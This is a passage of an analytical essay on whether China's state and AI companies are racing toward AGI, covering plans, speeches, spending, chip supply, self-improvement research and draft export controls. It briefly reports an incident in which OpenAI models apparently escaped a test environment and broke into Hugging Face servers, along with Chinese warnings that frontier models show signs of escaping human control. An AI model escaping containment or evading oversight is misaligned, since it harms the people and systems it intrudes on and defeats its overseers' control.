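China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, another contributor to Costigan and Webster's collection, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Triolo thinks AI has become the organising idea for transforming industry as a whole.

Only one clause uses the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). In Costigan's translation, it encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets tasks for a single year, omits AGI. She infers that officials regard AGI as worth pursuing over several years but not urgent.

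The inference is reasonable, although the work report covers the whole of government briefly and omits much of ministries' work. The wording of the clause may be better evidence. "Explore" is a weak verb, and planners who write of "pathways" probably do not think anyone has settled on one. Many Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models lead to AGI, and Zhu has called the companies' approach the wrong direction. If the drafters listened to these scientists, they would have written something like this clause.

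Some of the plan's language is much more combative. Chorzempa quotes its call to "storm heavily fortified positions" and its references to winning "the strategic initiative" in fierce international competition, and he finds the approach strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. Both governments do describe a contest, but a country can win the initiative and lose it again, so the phrase does not imply that the contest ends when somebody builds AGI.

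Planners drafted the text in 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed governments and before AI proved several famous mathematical conjectures. It records a cautious official judgement of AI systems that were much weaker than today's.

### Xi in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with his fullest recent public statement on AI. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, called it "a new engine" (新引擎) of world economic growth, and said it should empower every industry. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

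Xi came as close here as he ever has to stating the general-purpose-technology view, but his audience makes this weaker evidence of his private view than it looks. He was inaugurating the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai, and offering developing countries 5,000 training places. He also criticised governments that define national security too broadly, which is Beijing's usual complaint about American chip controls. A leader arguing for wider access to AI would compare it to electricity, which everybody can share, even if he privately thought it was closer to nuclear weapons.

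Other parts of the speech fit the comparison badly. Xi asked how people should live with machines once "machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考), a question that did not arise with electricity. He said that AI must remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) and that the faster the technology advances, the sooner governments must improve their measures against "loss of control" (失控). He also distinguished between risks from the technology itself and risks from its use.

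ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* concludes that Xi had raised technical AI safety onto the highest-level policy agenda. But much of the language was older. China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 already contained the phrase about human control, and Xi had asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in the 2025 study session. He gave these phrases more weight by repeating them to a world audience, but he did not change the policy.

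Xinhua, the state news agency, gave loss of control little attention in its official commentary that evening. The commentary covered Xi's four proposals but shortened the sentence about human control to the stock phrase "safe and controllable" (安全可控) and omitted his remark about measures against loss of control. Officials who relied on the commentary would have read mostly about growth and cooperation.

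A week later, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, was blunter. It discussed an incident in which OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The writer reported a growing opinion that loss of control is a real risk, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% and Elon Musk's prediction that AI could surpass people by 2030, but also presented the views of the sceptic Yann LeCun. The commentary blamed America's market-led approach and insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the solution. It has far less authority than a speech by Xi, but it shows that editors close to the Party leadership were following the Western debate about AGI in some detail.

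### The state security minister's warning

Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence and hunts for spies at home. On 13 September 2026 he published an article about AI in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a journal for internet regulators. According to the long extract that JRJ, a financial news site, carried, he listed six risks:

- political security
- cyberattacks
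- leaks of secrets
- foreign monopoly of technology
- disruption of social order
- a change in the nature of war

On the first, he warned that hostile forces could use cheap fake video and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict, which would "directly threaten our political security" (直接威胁我政治安全). The six do not include AI escaping human control.

Foreign reporters focused on the political warning, as in Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing fears people using AI to tear society apart more immediately than it fears rogue machines. She may well be right, but the order of Chen's list is weak evidence for this. Party doctrine makes political security the foundation of all other security, so a state security minister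 would put it first in an article on almost any subject.

Chen wrote that two American models, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, had moved cyber conflict into a stage of "AI against AI" (AI对AI). On war, he argued that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will "hold the initiative on the battlefield" (掌握战场主动权). He had made a related point in an April article in *Qiushi* on threats to China. According to Trivium China (2026), a research firm, he cited the use of AI in the American and Israeli conflict with Iran as proof of AI's tremendous impact on future warfare. Chen plainly believes that AI converts into military power, but his examples are all existing systems that don't need AGI.

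He also fears exclusion. Under the fourth risk, he accused unnamed countries of using blacklists, export controls and closed ecosystems to keep others from catching up. He describes China being shut out through chips and regulations, and does not mention a superintelligence that lets its owner dictate terms.

Chen proposed administrative remedies. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, reports that he tied them to the Five-Year Plan's programme for modernising national security. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive risk control system set up quickly. He also told readers to "seize the initiative" (抢占先机) in AI, so he was not arguing for holding back.

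### The reply to "super intelligence"

In September, the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". When reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry for its view, the spokesperson said on 26 September that China "respects the American side's formulation" (尊重美方的提法), according to the Chinese text published by Phoenix. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) translated *tifa* (提法), the word for "formulation", as "choice of the term".

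The spokesperson kept using *rengong zhineng* ("artificial intelligence"), politely leaving the new word to the Americans, and added that the technology was still developing and that countries could look for consensus. This casts doubt on the White House's account of an agreement but reveals little about whether Xi expects superintelligence. The Chinese government could have avoided the word because it took superintelligence very seriously and didn't want to apply the term to ordinary software such as spam filters, or because it thought superintelligence was fantasy.

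### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published the strongest warning so far, in an article on the global governance of AI by a writer using the name Qing Yuan. The writer said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that people did not intend and might even "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存).

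Outside China, "intelligence explosion" usually means runaway self-improvement by AI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The rest of the article better fits the first meaning. Qing Yuan describes AI as capable of "autonomous iteration" (自主迭代) and says advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, to the point where existing methods cannot predict what they will be able to do.

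Analysts disagree about how far the article speaks for the leadership. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Others may read it as the journal's own view. The two readings are compatible, and the journal contains evidence for each.

The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and the journal's editors would not print a sentence about human extinction by accident. On 27 November its website republished part of the article with the passage unchanged. Qing Yuan also presented the argument as an application of Xi's Shanghai speech, which gives it some political protection.

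However, the passage is a single sentence in a long article that is mostly about slow negotiations, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American export controls. The byline, Qing Yuan, includes no title or institution. Party publications often use pen names for articles that editors write together. If Qing Yuan is one, the article probably went through more review than a scholar's essay would, but it doesn't commit any named leader to its view. Three days later, the Chinese government went back to the old phrase about human control in its account of Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen.

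The company that publishes *Qiushi* also produces *Hongqi Wengao*, where Yang had argued nearly the opposite in June. He wrote that AI has no independent will, that it remains a "tool of production" (生产工具), and that treating it as a kind of mind could lead to strategic misjudgement. In his view, global competition was moving from model size to practical use, where China is strong. Yang was one of three scholars invited by the editors, so he ranks below Qing Yuan. His argument also suits China, which he admits still depends on foreigners for its best training chips. Even so, one Party publisher printed both views within six months, which suggests that the leadership had not imposed a single answer.

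The article's recommendations are mild compared with its warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not call for slower development. Someone convinced that extinction was a near-term risk would presumably start with frontier models. The most likely explanation is that the idea of extinction risk has become respectable near the top of the Party, but nobody has yet worked out what policy should follow from it.

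The passage partly supports the winner-take-all view, since Qing Yuan accepts something like the compounding belief, that AI can drive its own improvement. But the writer also expects the danger to cross borders and says that no country can manage it alone, which counts against the view because no country would win from an explosion that nobody controls.

### Which beliefs the texts support

| Belief | Texts that point towards it | Texts that point away |
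|---|---|---|
| Attainability | The Politburo in 2023 and the Five-Year Plan, if the term means AGI | Yang: AI is a tool with no mind of its own |
| Nearness | None gives a date for AGI | The Five-Year Plan: "explore" pathways |
| Compounding | Qing Yuan on an intelligence explosion | Yang: competition is moving from scale to use |
| Exclusion | Chen on foreign controls; the "first-mover advantage" of 2017 | Xi: AI should be a symphony, not one country's solo |
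| Conversion | Chen on the battlefield; Xi on economic growth | None denies it |
| Control | Xi: people can keep AI under control with the right measures | Qing Yuan: models already show signs of escaping |

Support is strongest for conversion, which someone who sees AI as a general-purpose technology would also accept. It is weakest for nearness, as it was among American leaders. Chinese and American leaders differ most clearly over control. Trump and his cabinet speak mainly about the danger of losing to China, and Trump calls AI's other dangers manageable. Chinese leaders have said repeatedly for three years that people must stay in control of AI, which is consistent with the Party's distrust of anything it does not command.

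No official text examined here combines all six beliefs. Chen comes closest to describing a contest with a winner, and he applies the idea to cyberattacks, supply chains and the battlefield.

### What silence can show

Geopolitechs observes that because Chinese officials say so little about AGI, Americans resort to guesses, including that China has a hidden Manhattan Project. That guess is hard to dismiss because China has hidden such a programme before. Mao Zedong called the atomic bomb a paper tiger in 1946, but his government secretly decided to build one in 1955 and kept the work out of public view until the first test in October 1964.

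Chinese leaders' silence about AGI is evidence of their views only to the extent that they would speak about it if they thought it decisive. Beijing does not usually hide its technological ambitions. Its planners openly name humanoid robots, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear fusion as priorities, so their reticence about AGI suggests that it matters less to them. Private companies build China's leading models, and as Costigan explains, officials steer those companies through public plans and slogans. If the leadership wanted every laboratory to race for AGI, it would normally publish that goal.

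China's incentive to play down AGI while it is behind weakens this inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that leaders who held the winner-take-all view would say this little about AGI, and a 90% chance that leaders who did not hold it would. An analyst who initially thought it 30% likely that China's leaders hold the view should then lower that estimate only modestly, to about 22%. An analyst who thought believers would almost certainly hide their belief should hardly change the estimate.

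Counting documents that don't mention AGI adds little evidence, because ministries and newspapers copy the leadership's wording. A departure from that wording is therefore more informative than another repetition of it. Qing Yuan's sentence would be far stronger evidence if Xi or the Politburo used it.

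## Whether China is racing toward AGI

Chinese leaders say so little about AGI that outside observers have reached opposite conclusions about what China is doing. These observers disagree partly about what "racing" means. Here, a country is racing toward AGI if it has made AGI its goal and accepts large sacrifices or risks to get there before a rival. Heavy spending on AI is not enough. "China" is ambiguous too, because the state and the companies have different aims and budgets. American export controls may also be holding back people who would otherwise race. It is quite possible that the Chinese state is not racing, and that several Chinese companies would like to but don't have enough chips.

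### Who tells the story of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on AI risk, made the best-known case against the idea of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He wrote that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this conclusion with approval. In September 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, gave their reasons in The Wire China. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate. They added that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of anything like the Manhattan Project.

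American companies have benefited from warnings about Chinese competition. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors while arguing against restrictions on facial recognition. Opponents of a California AI safety bill used the same warning in 2024.

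This history is a good reason to discount what American companies say about China, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. A claim invented to win funding in 2017 could have become true by 2026. The publications that make the case for discounting these companies' claims are also less independent than they look. The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the essay in The Wire China. Together, the two articles and *The Most Dangerous Fiction* deserve little more weight than one informed opinion.

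Ó hÉigeartaigh's position is more careful than his title. Amadori and colleagues quote him as finding it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He also observes that people who regard superintelligence as fantasy may support some of the same policies as people who expect it soon, because AI matters in ordinary competition between states. A new data centre or research institute may therefore reflect either belief, which is a problem for both sides of the argument about China.

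### Chan's several races

Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, reaches a similar conclusion. He told a House committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI, but wanted to use AI as a general-purpose technology across manufacturing, health care, education and government (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). According to Chan, Chinese developers compete mainly on the efficiency of their models, on adoption, and on putting AI into physical machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* calls these "other axes of progress".

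The efficiency of Chinese models is poor evidence of whether China is racing toward AGI. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text, and on storing a model's numbers at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Any laboratory short of chips would use these methods, including one racing to build AGI. Chan himself says the Chinese laboratories use them largely out of necessity.

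Adoption is somewhat better evidence. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, and Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. A company that expected its next model to be decisive would keep the weights private. But a company several months behind the frontier gives its American rivals little by publishing, and gains users it could not otherwise reach. Open release therefore suggests that these companies do not expect to be first, but it is weaker evidence about whether they want to be.

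In his testimony, Chan describes China's effort to build a self-sufficient semiconductor industry as "a Manhattan Project-like program". The state supports makers of every kind of chipmaking equipment, Huawei coordinates a network of factories and suppliers, and the new Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures". This shows that the Chinese state is willing to mobilise for a technology at great expense, but it has done nothing comparable for AGI.

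China's effort to make its own chips could be part of a race toward AGI, since a planner who wanted AGI and could not buy enough chips would start by learning to make them. But the effort fits badly with a belief that AGI is near. China began its large push for chips in 2014, and Chan expects its chips to remain well behind Nvidia's for the foreseeable future. A planner who thought AGI was two or three years away would also gather the chips already in the country and use them to train one very large model.

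### AI Plus in practice

Provincial officials can meet the AI Plus targets by getting hospitals and factories to install existing models, but helping a laboratory train a better model does not count toward those targets. VandeHei describes Chinese officials as focused on AI use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between an imaginary Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and an imaginary Skeptic. The Skeptic's strongest evidence is how ministries allocated money. After the Politburo mentioned *tongyong rengong zhineng* in 2023, the industry ministry listed it as a subject for funding, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects involved data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. An earlier state "megaproject" for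 AI had spent about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

The Believer answers that DeepSeek changed the leadership's mind. Within weeks of DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. But hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and the work report that Liang discussed with Li promised only "extensive application" of large models. Over the following months, officials and companies added DeepSeek's model to existing products, from the messaging service WeChat to air conditioners. A government racing toward AGI might also have cut its licensing rules, but Baidu, which demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, had to wait months for permission to release it to the general public, and later applicants have faced similar delays. These delays are weaker evidence, since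 a government can hold back public chatbots while it speeds up research.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, rejects the contrast between adopting AI and pursuing AGI. It argues that adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, which support frontier research, and that this research gives China general intelligence that it controls. The article traces the pursuit of AGI from the 2017 plan to local programmes. The city of Beijing helped set up an AGI institute in 2020 and adopted measures on AGI in 2023, Anhui province wrote a three-year action plan, and Shanghai invited proposals for several branches of AGI research in April 2025.

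The local programmes are real, and they show that some Chinese officials are interested in AGI. The article's claims about the national government are much weaker, because they often depend on treating other terms as if they meant AGI. Its evidence that AGI had entered national industrial policy by June 2025 is a ministry readout about "general large models" (通用大模型), the ordinary Chinese name for models such as DeepSeek's. It also describes AI Plus as setting "AGI-linked targets", although the programme's text never mentions AGI.

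In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, published in spring 2026, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, pointed out that the new Five-Year Plan mentions AGI and general-purpose large models separately, as different lines of work. If she is right, the plan's single clause about AGI probably refers to something beyond current models, which supports the Jamestown Foundation's case. But much of the article's earlier evidence was about large models, so the same distinction would rule it out.

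The absence of the word "AGI" from AI Plus proves less than Chan and Transformer suggest. Qian writes that state-backed laboratories interpret the programme creatively and use it to justify research on agents and automated science that they hope will lead to AGI. An official who approves a grant for AI in drug discovery may unintentionally be funding AGI research. Some AI Plus money therefore supports people who want AGI, even though the leaders who set up the programme wanted economic growth.

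### State institutes and the Wuhan experiment

William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown's CSET make the most detailed case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. They think Western analysts miss this because they are looking for a Chinese copy of OpenAI. In a CSET article excerpted in Daily Planet, they or colleagues who share their view accept that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but say it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI".

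Hannas, Chang and Chou's main example is Wuhan, a city of more than ten million people in central China. Their 2025 paper, *Wuhan's AI Development*, describes two projects there. In 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform for "autonomously controllable AGI", which was to bring AI into the city's industries. In 2022, Peking University opened an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator". The institute's chief scientist, Zhu Song-Chun, also heads Beijing's AGI institute.

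The simulator places many software agents in a three-dimensional model of a city and combines them with data about real people and public services. Officials can use it to test policies and monitor people's movements. The researchers also want the AI to learn continuously from the city. They believe that a system with built-in goals and values that acts in a realistic environment can reach general intelligence with far less data than a language model needs. China's main science-funding agency included related work in its 2025 guide to AGI research. Hannas and colleagues conclude that China's national government shares the goal of AGI and that China and the United States are in a race.

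Wuhan is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state pay for AGI research, but much weaker evidence of a race, because its computing resources are small. Its AI computing centre, which hosts the city's leading model, had a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024. An Nvidia H200 chip performs roughly one petaflop, or a thousand trillion operations a second, in the number format common in AI training. If the centre's figure uses the same format, its capacity matched about 400 of those chips. All of Wuhan's computing centres together were projected to have 30 exaflops in 2025, equivalent to about 30,000 H200s. That is less than half of what Washington later approved for Alibaba alone.

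Hannas and colleagues would object that this measures the wrong thing, since Zhu's method aims to do without huge amounts of computing. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) develop the point in a second report, *China's Embodied AI*, arguing that China has a broader idea of how to reach AGI than the United States does, and that robots, drones and vehicles that learn from the physical world are central to it. They think China can enrich itself by putting AI into the economy and achieve AGI at the same time.

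China's spending on robots is weak evidence of what its leaders believe about AGI, because a country with such a low birth rate would want factory robots anyway. MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, attributes Beijing's enthusiasm for embodied AI to a growing shortage of workers, rising wages and a wish to keep whole industries inside China. It lists AGI as a benefit that officials "possibly" have in mind.

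Embodied AI is also slow to develop, because robots collect data in real time and factories have to build each one. Qian notes that the Chinese version of self-improvement, in which machines learn from acting in the world, would take far longer than the months that some American executives talk about. A state that relied on this method would be pursuing AGI without much sense of a deadline. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "pilled" is slang for convinced.

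### What the companies want

Several Chinese founders openly say that AGI is their goal. Liang of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), talked about planning for AGI and aiming to lead the world. In July 2026 he told employees in a letter that the company would start a "Touch High" plan, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026).

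Other Chinese technology leaders are less interested in AGI. Robin Li of Baidu said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts an American pursuit of AGI with China's use of AI for practical problems. ChinaTalk notes that the start-up 01.AI has backed away from building its own large models.

Founders have reasons to exaggerate. Qian points out that Zhipu's chief executive described the company's path to AGI in an interview just before it went public. Wu also gave an openly commercial reason for Alibaba's goal. He said that AGI would do more than 80% of what people can do and that, because wages make up half of the world's output, it would create the world's largest industry. A chief executive could believe this and still expect to share that industry with American competitors.

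The Chinese laboratories' behaviour suggests that they sincerely want AGI but have limited means. DeepSeek's parent company, an investment firm, funded its research without outside investors, and Liang complained that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. By the spring of 2026 Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. American laboratories also accuse several Chinese ones of distilling American models on a large scale. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of their progress. To the extent that they depend on it, they are following American laboratories closely, because copying a rival's answers is not enough to overtake it.

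jacquesthibs, an AI safety researcher who follows Chinese debates, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". 

If jacquesthibs is right, they expect machines that match people but have thought less about machines that far surpass them. A company with that outlook would foresee an enormous market but have less reason to expect one winner could dominate everyone else. Wu's remark about superintelligence is an exception.

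### The money

Chinese commitments to AI sound enormous, but most of them cover many years and many industries. ChinaTalk and Chan give the main figures.

| Commitment | Date | Total | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of China | January 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion | The whole AI industry, including chips, data and robotics |
| Third round of the "Big Fund" | 2024 | $47 billion | Not fixed | Chip manufacturing |
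| National venture capital fund | 2025 | $138 billion over about 20 years | $7 billion | Embodied AI and other advanced technology |
| Alibaba | February 2025, raised that September | More than $53 billion over three years | About $18 billion | Cloud and AI computing |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Plans as of February 2026 | $650 billion in one year | $650 billion | Mainly AI data centres |

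Alibaba's three-year plan, the largest AI infrastructure investment any private Chinese company had announced, equals about one month of the four American companies' planned spending in 2026. The gap has grown since 2024, when Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent about $206 billion, or 12 times Alibaba's planned annual average. For 2026, with Meta included, the multiple is about 36. Even if the Big Fund spent all its money in a single year, the four Chinese commitments would total roughly $100 billion, or 15% of the American total. The table leaves out ByteDance, Tencent, the state telecom companies and local governments, so the true gap is smaller, though still very large.

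The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate emphasizes the Bank of China's trillion yuan in financing. Several ministries and most of the big technology companies sent people to the launch, where the bank's chairman called large models a strategic pillar of national security. Amadori and colleagues likewise count a trillion-yuan Chinese investment in AI and robotics among the signs that governments are becoming interested in AGI. But the bank is offering loans, bonds, insurance and leasing as well as equity, and the money can also go to new materials, biomanufacturing and low-flying drones. State banks also prefer borrowers who are likely to repay them, so they may be reluctant to lend to a laboratory betting everything on AGI.

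The totals are better evidence of what each side can afford than of what it believes. American companies have more capital and can buy the best chips, so they would outspend Chinese companies even if both were equally convinced that AGI was near. The American figure also covers four companies, so comparing it with Chinese state funds does not show that Washington is racing while Beijing is not. How China divides its money is better evidence of its beliefs. It spreads funds over many technologies, as a government would if it saw AI as useful nearly everywhere.

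### Whether a shortage of chips hides the intent

Export controls may have kept China from building larger clusters, so the small size of its clusters may not reveal its intentions. The Believer says that Chinese companies would build larger clusters if they had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that their owners scattered them among many small data centres and left many idle. On this view, China didn't build large clusters because no one there believed in AGI strongly enough to gather the chips.

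The scattering of chips has other explanations. The chips belonged to competing companies and local governments, and came from different manufacturers whose products do not work well together. Many were much weaker than the ones American laboratories were using. No private company could have fixed this by itself, but the Chinese state could have, because it can order telecom companies and local governments to give up equipment and had at least two years to do so. The scattered chips are therefore fairly good evidence that the state was not racing, but poor evidence about whether the companies were.

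China has national programmes to share computing power. Wuhan's centres belong to a network called C2NET and to a project that sends data from the richer eastern provinces to be processed further inland. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures on AGI also called for pooling computing power from several cloud providers. These arrangements help many users find spare capacity, but they are much less useful for training one frontier model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and long distances slow that exchange. Transformer reported in the spring of 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to centralise compute.

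The Skeptic's claim that Chinese chips sit only in small clusters went out of date in September 2026, when Zhipu announced that it was running a model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* (2026). A company can now assemble a very large cluster without Nvidia. But Zhipu was using the cluster to answer customers' requests, which is easy to divide among machines, unlike training, and its engineers had to work around limited memory and slow connections between the chips. The cluster shows that Zhipu had enough paying customers to need it, but not that anyone in China has gathered a similar number of chips to train a frontier model.

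Beijing's delay in admitting the H200, and its limits on how many could enter the mainland, are more revealing. A government that thought AGI was near and decisive would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing may have been protecting Huawei's market or worrying about hidden weaknesses in American hardware, and its companies could still use the chips abroad, so it did not give up all of that computing power. Still, it accepted a delay of several months to help its own chip industry, and a delay of that length would do serious harm only if China were in a race.

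The supply of Chinese chips is growing quickly. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, a smaller company, planned to deliver 500,000. Chinese chip manufacturers hope to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within two years. As supply improves, a chip shortage will become a less convincing explanation for China's lack of huge training clusters.

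Qian suggests that the shortage of chips may also be shaping what Chinese researchers believe. China is at a serious disadvantage if AGI depends on automating software research with enormous amounts of computing, but its factories give it an advantage if AGI depends on robots and physical data. People tend to like theories that favour them, and Qian thinks this is also true of American researchers, who have plenty of chips. Chinese enthusiasm for the slower method could therefore fade once China has more chips. This is perhaps the best reason to doubt that China's present behaviour shows what it would do with more compute.

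### Self-improving AI

In 2026, Chinese laboratories began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. The compounding belief depends mostly on recursive self-improvement, so the laboratories' interest in it is stronger evidence than another promise to build AGI.

In March Luo Fuli, who leads model development at Xiaomi, told a room full of policymakers and investors at a state-backed technology forum in Beijing that there was already an "actionable path" to models that evolve by themselves (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). In September researchers from leading universities and technology companies published the report *The Last AI Built by Humans* (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*). By November Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it would create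 new risks for human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improvement as "a very plain idea".

Zhipu's first published result on AI self-improvement also came from its 100,000-chip cluster. An agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model looked for bottlenecks in the system that served GLM-5.3-Flash, proposed fixes and wrote some of the code. The system's throughput roughly tripled in about two weeks. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) presents this as AI improving itself autonomously, but Zhipu's Tang Jie said that full self-improvement was still far off. The model had been newly installed on unfamiliar hardware, where large early gains are common, and human engineers took part throughout. The work made the same model cheaper to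 serve, which is useful to a company short of chips but a long way from an AI designing a more capable successor.

Some work on recursive self-improvement began before companies used that term. Qian describes a system at the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, that fed records of its own work back into its training and found more than 100 new model designs in two days. The institute connected the research to AI Plus and did not call it recursive self-improvement. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI wrote 80% of its new code. Qian argues that companies automate programming because it saves money, whatever they think about AGI.

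Her explanation weakens the case for judging Chinese companies' interest in self-improvement by how often they mention it. They rarely mentioned it in 2025, and analysts who concluded that they were uninterested were probably wrong. Now that the companies have started to mention it, analysts who see a race may be reacting to a change in vocabulary. But Chinese policymakers have clearly now heard their own engineers argue that a lead would compound, an idea they could have dismissed as American before 2026.

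### The draft export controls

A state in a race also tries to keep its technology from its rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives the lack of nuclear-style secrecy and technology controls as one reason to doubt that a race has begun. There were some earlier signs of caution, though. For example, Amadori and colleagues cite reports that China had warned its AI leaders against travelling to the United States in case they were detained or pressed for secrets.

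On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

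The draft rules are the best new evidence that Beijing's view of frontier AI may be changing, because under them Chinese companies could lose sales and hard-won foreign users. But the draft also makes open-source exports easier, which a government that held the winner-take-all view would be unlikely to do. It looks more like the policy of a government that wants to keep its options open in case the most advanced systems turn out to matter a great deal. The draft also appeared a month before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and gave China controls to bargain with, much like the American controls Beijing has complained about for years.

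### The answer under each meaning of "racing"

There is the least evidence about what the state would do with more chips, because that depends on how officials would behave in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

| Claim | Evidence for | Evidence against | Judgement in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the state fund research meant to lead to AGI | Institutes in Beijing and Wuhan; local programmes; the science agency's funding guide | Some officials use the Chinese term for any general-purpose AI | Almost certainly true |
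| The state is racing to AGI | The drive for chips; the draft export controls | Adoption targets; no pooling of chips for training; limits on H200 imports | Probably false |
| Some companies aim to build AGI | Statements and research at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot | Founders gain from saying so; Baidu and Huawei are doubtful | True |
| Some companies are racing to AGI | Work on self-improving AI; DeepSeek's long-term research | Small budgets; open release; reliance on distillation | True of a few, as far as their means allow |
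| Those companies would race harder with more chips | Demand for Nvidia's chips; their stated goals | Zhipu used its largest known cluster to serve customers | Probably true |
| The state would race if it had more chips | Beliefs may change as chips become plentiful | It left existing chips scattered and limited imports | Uncertain, but more likely false than true |

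## What the two militaries expect from AGI

In their publications, the American and Chinese militaries mostly describe many AI tools spread through the force, but the public record has gaps on both sides. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that Beijing is not racing toward AGI, acknowledges that he cannot see into China's defence sector. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article from the Chinese military's official newspaper, points out this limitation. It matters because a government with a secret plan for AGI might well give the work to its armed forces. The Pentagon keeps parts of its AI plans in classified annexes, and serving American officers seldom discuss AGI in public.

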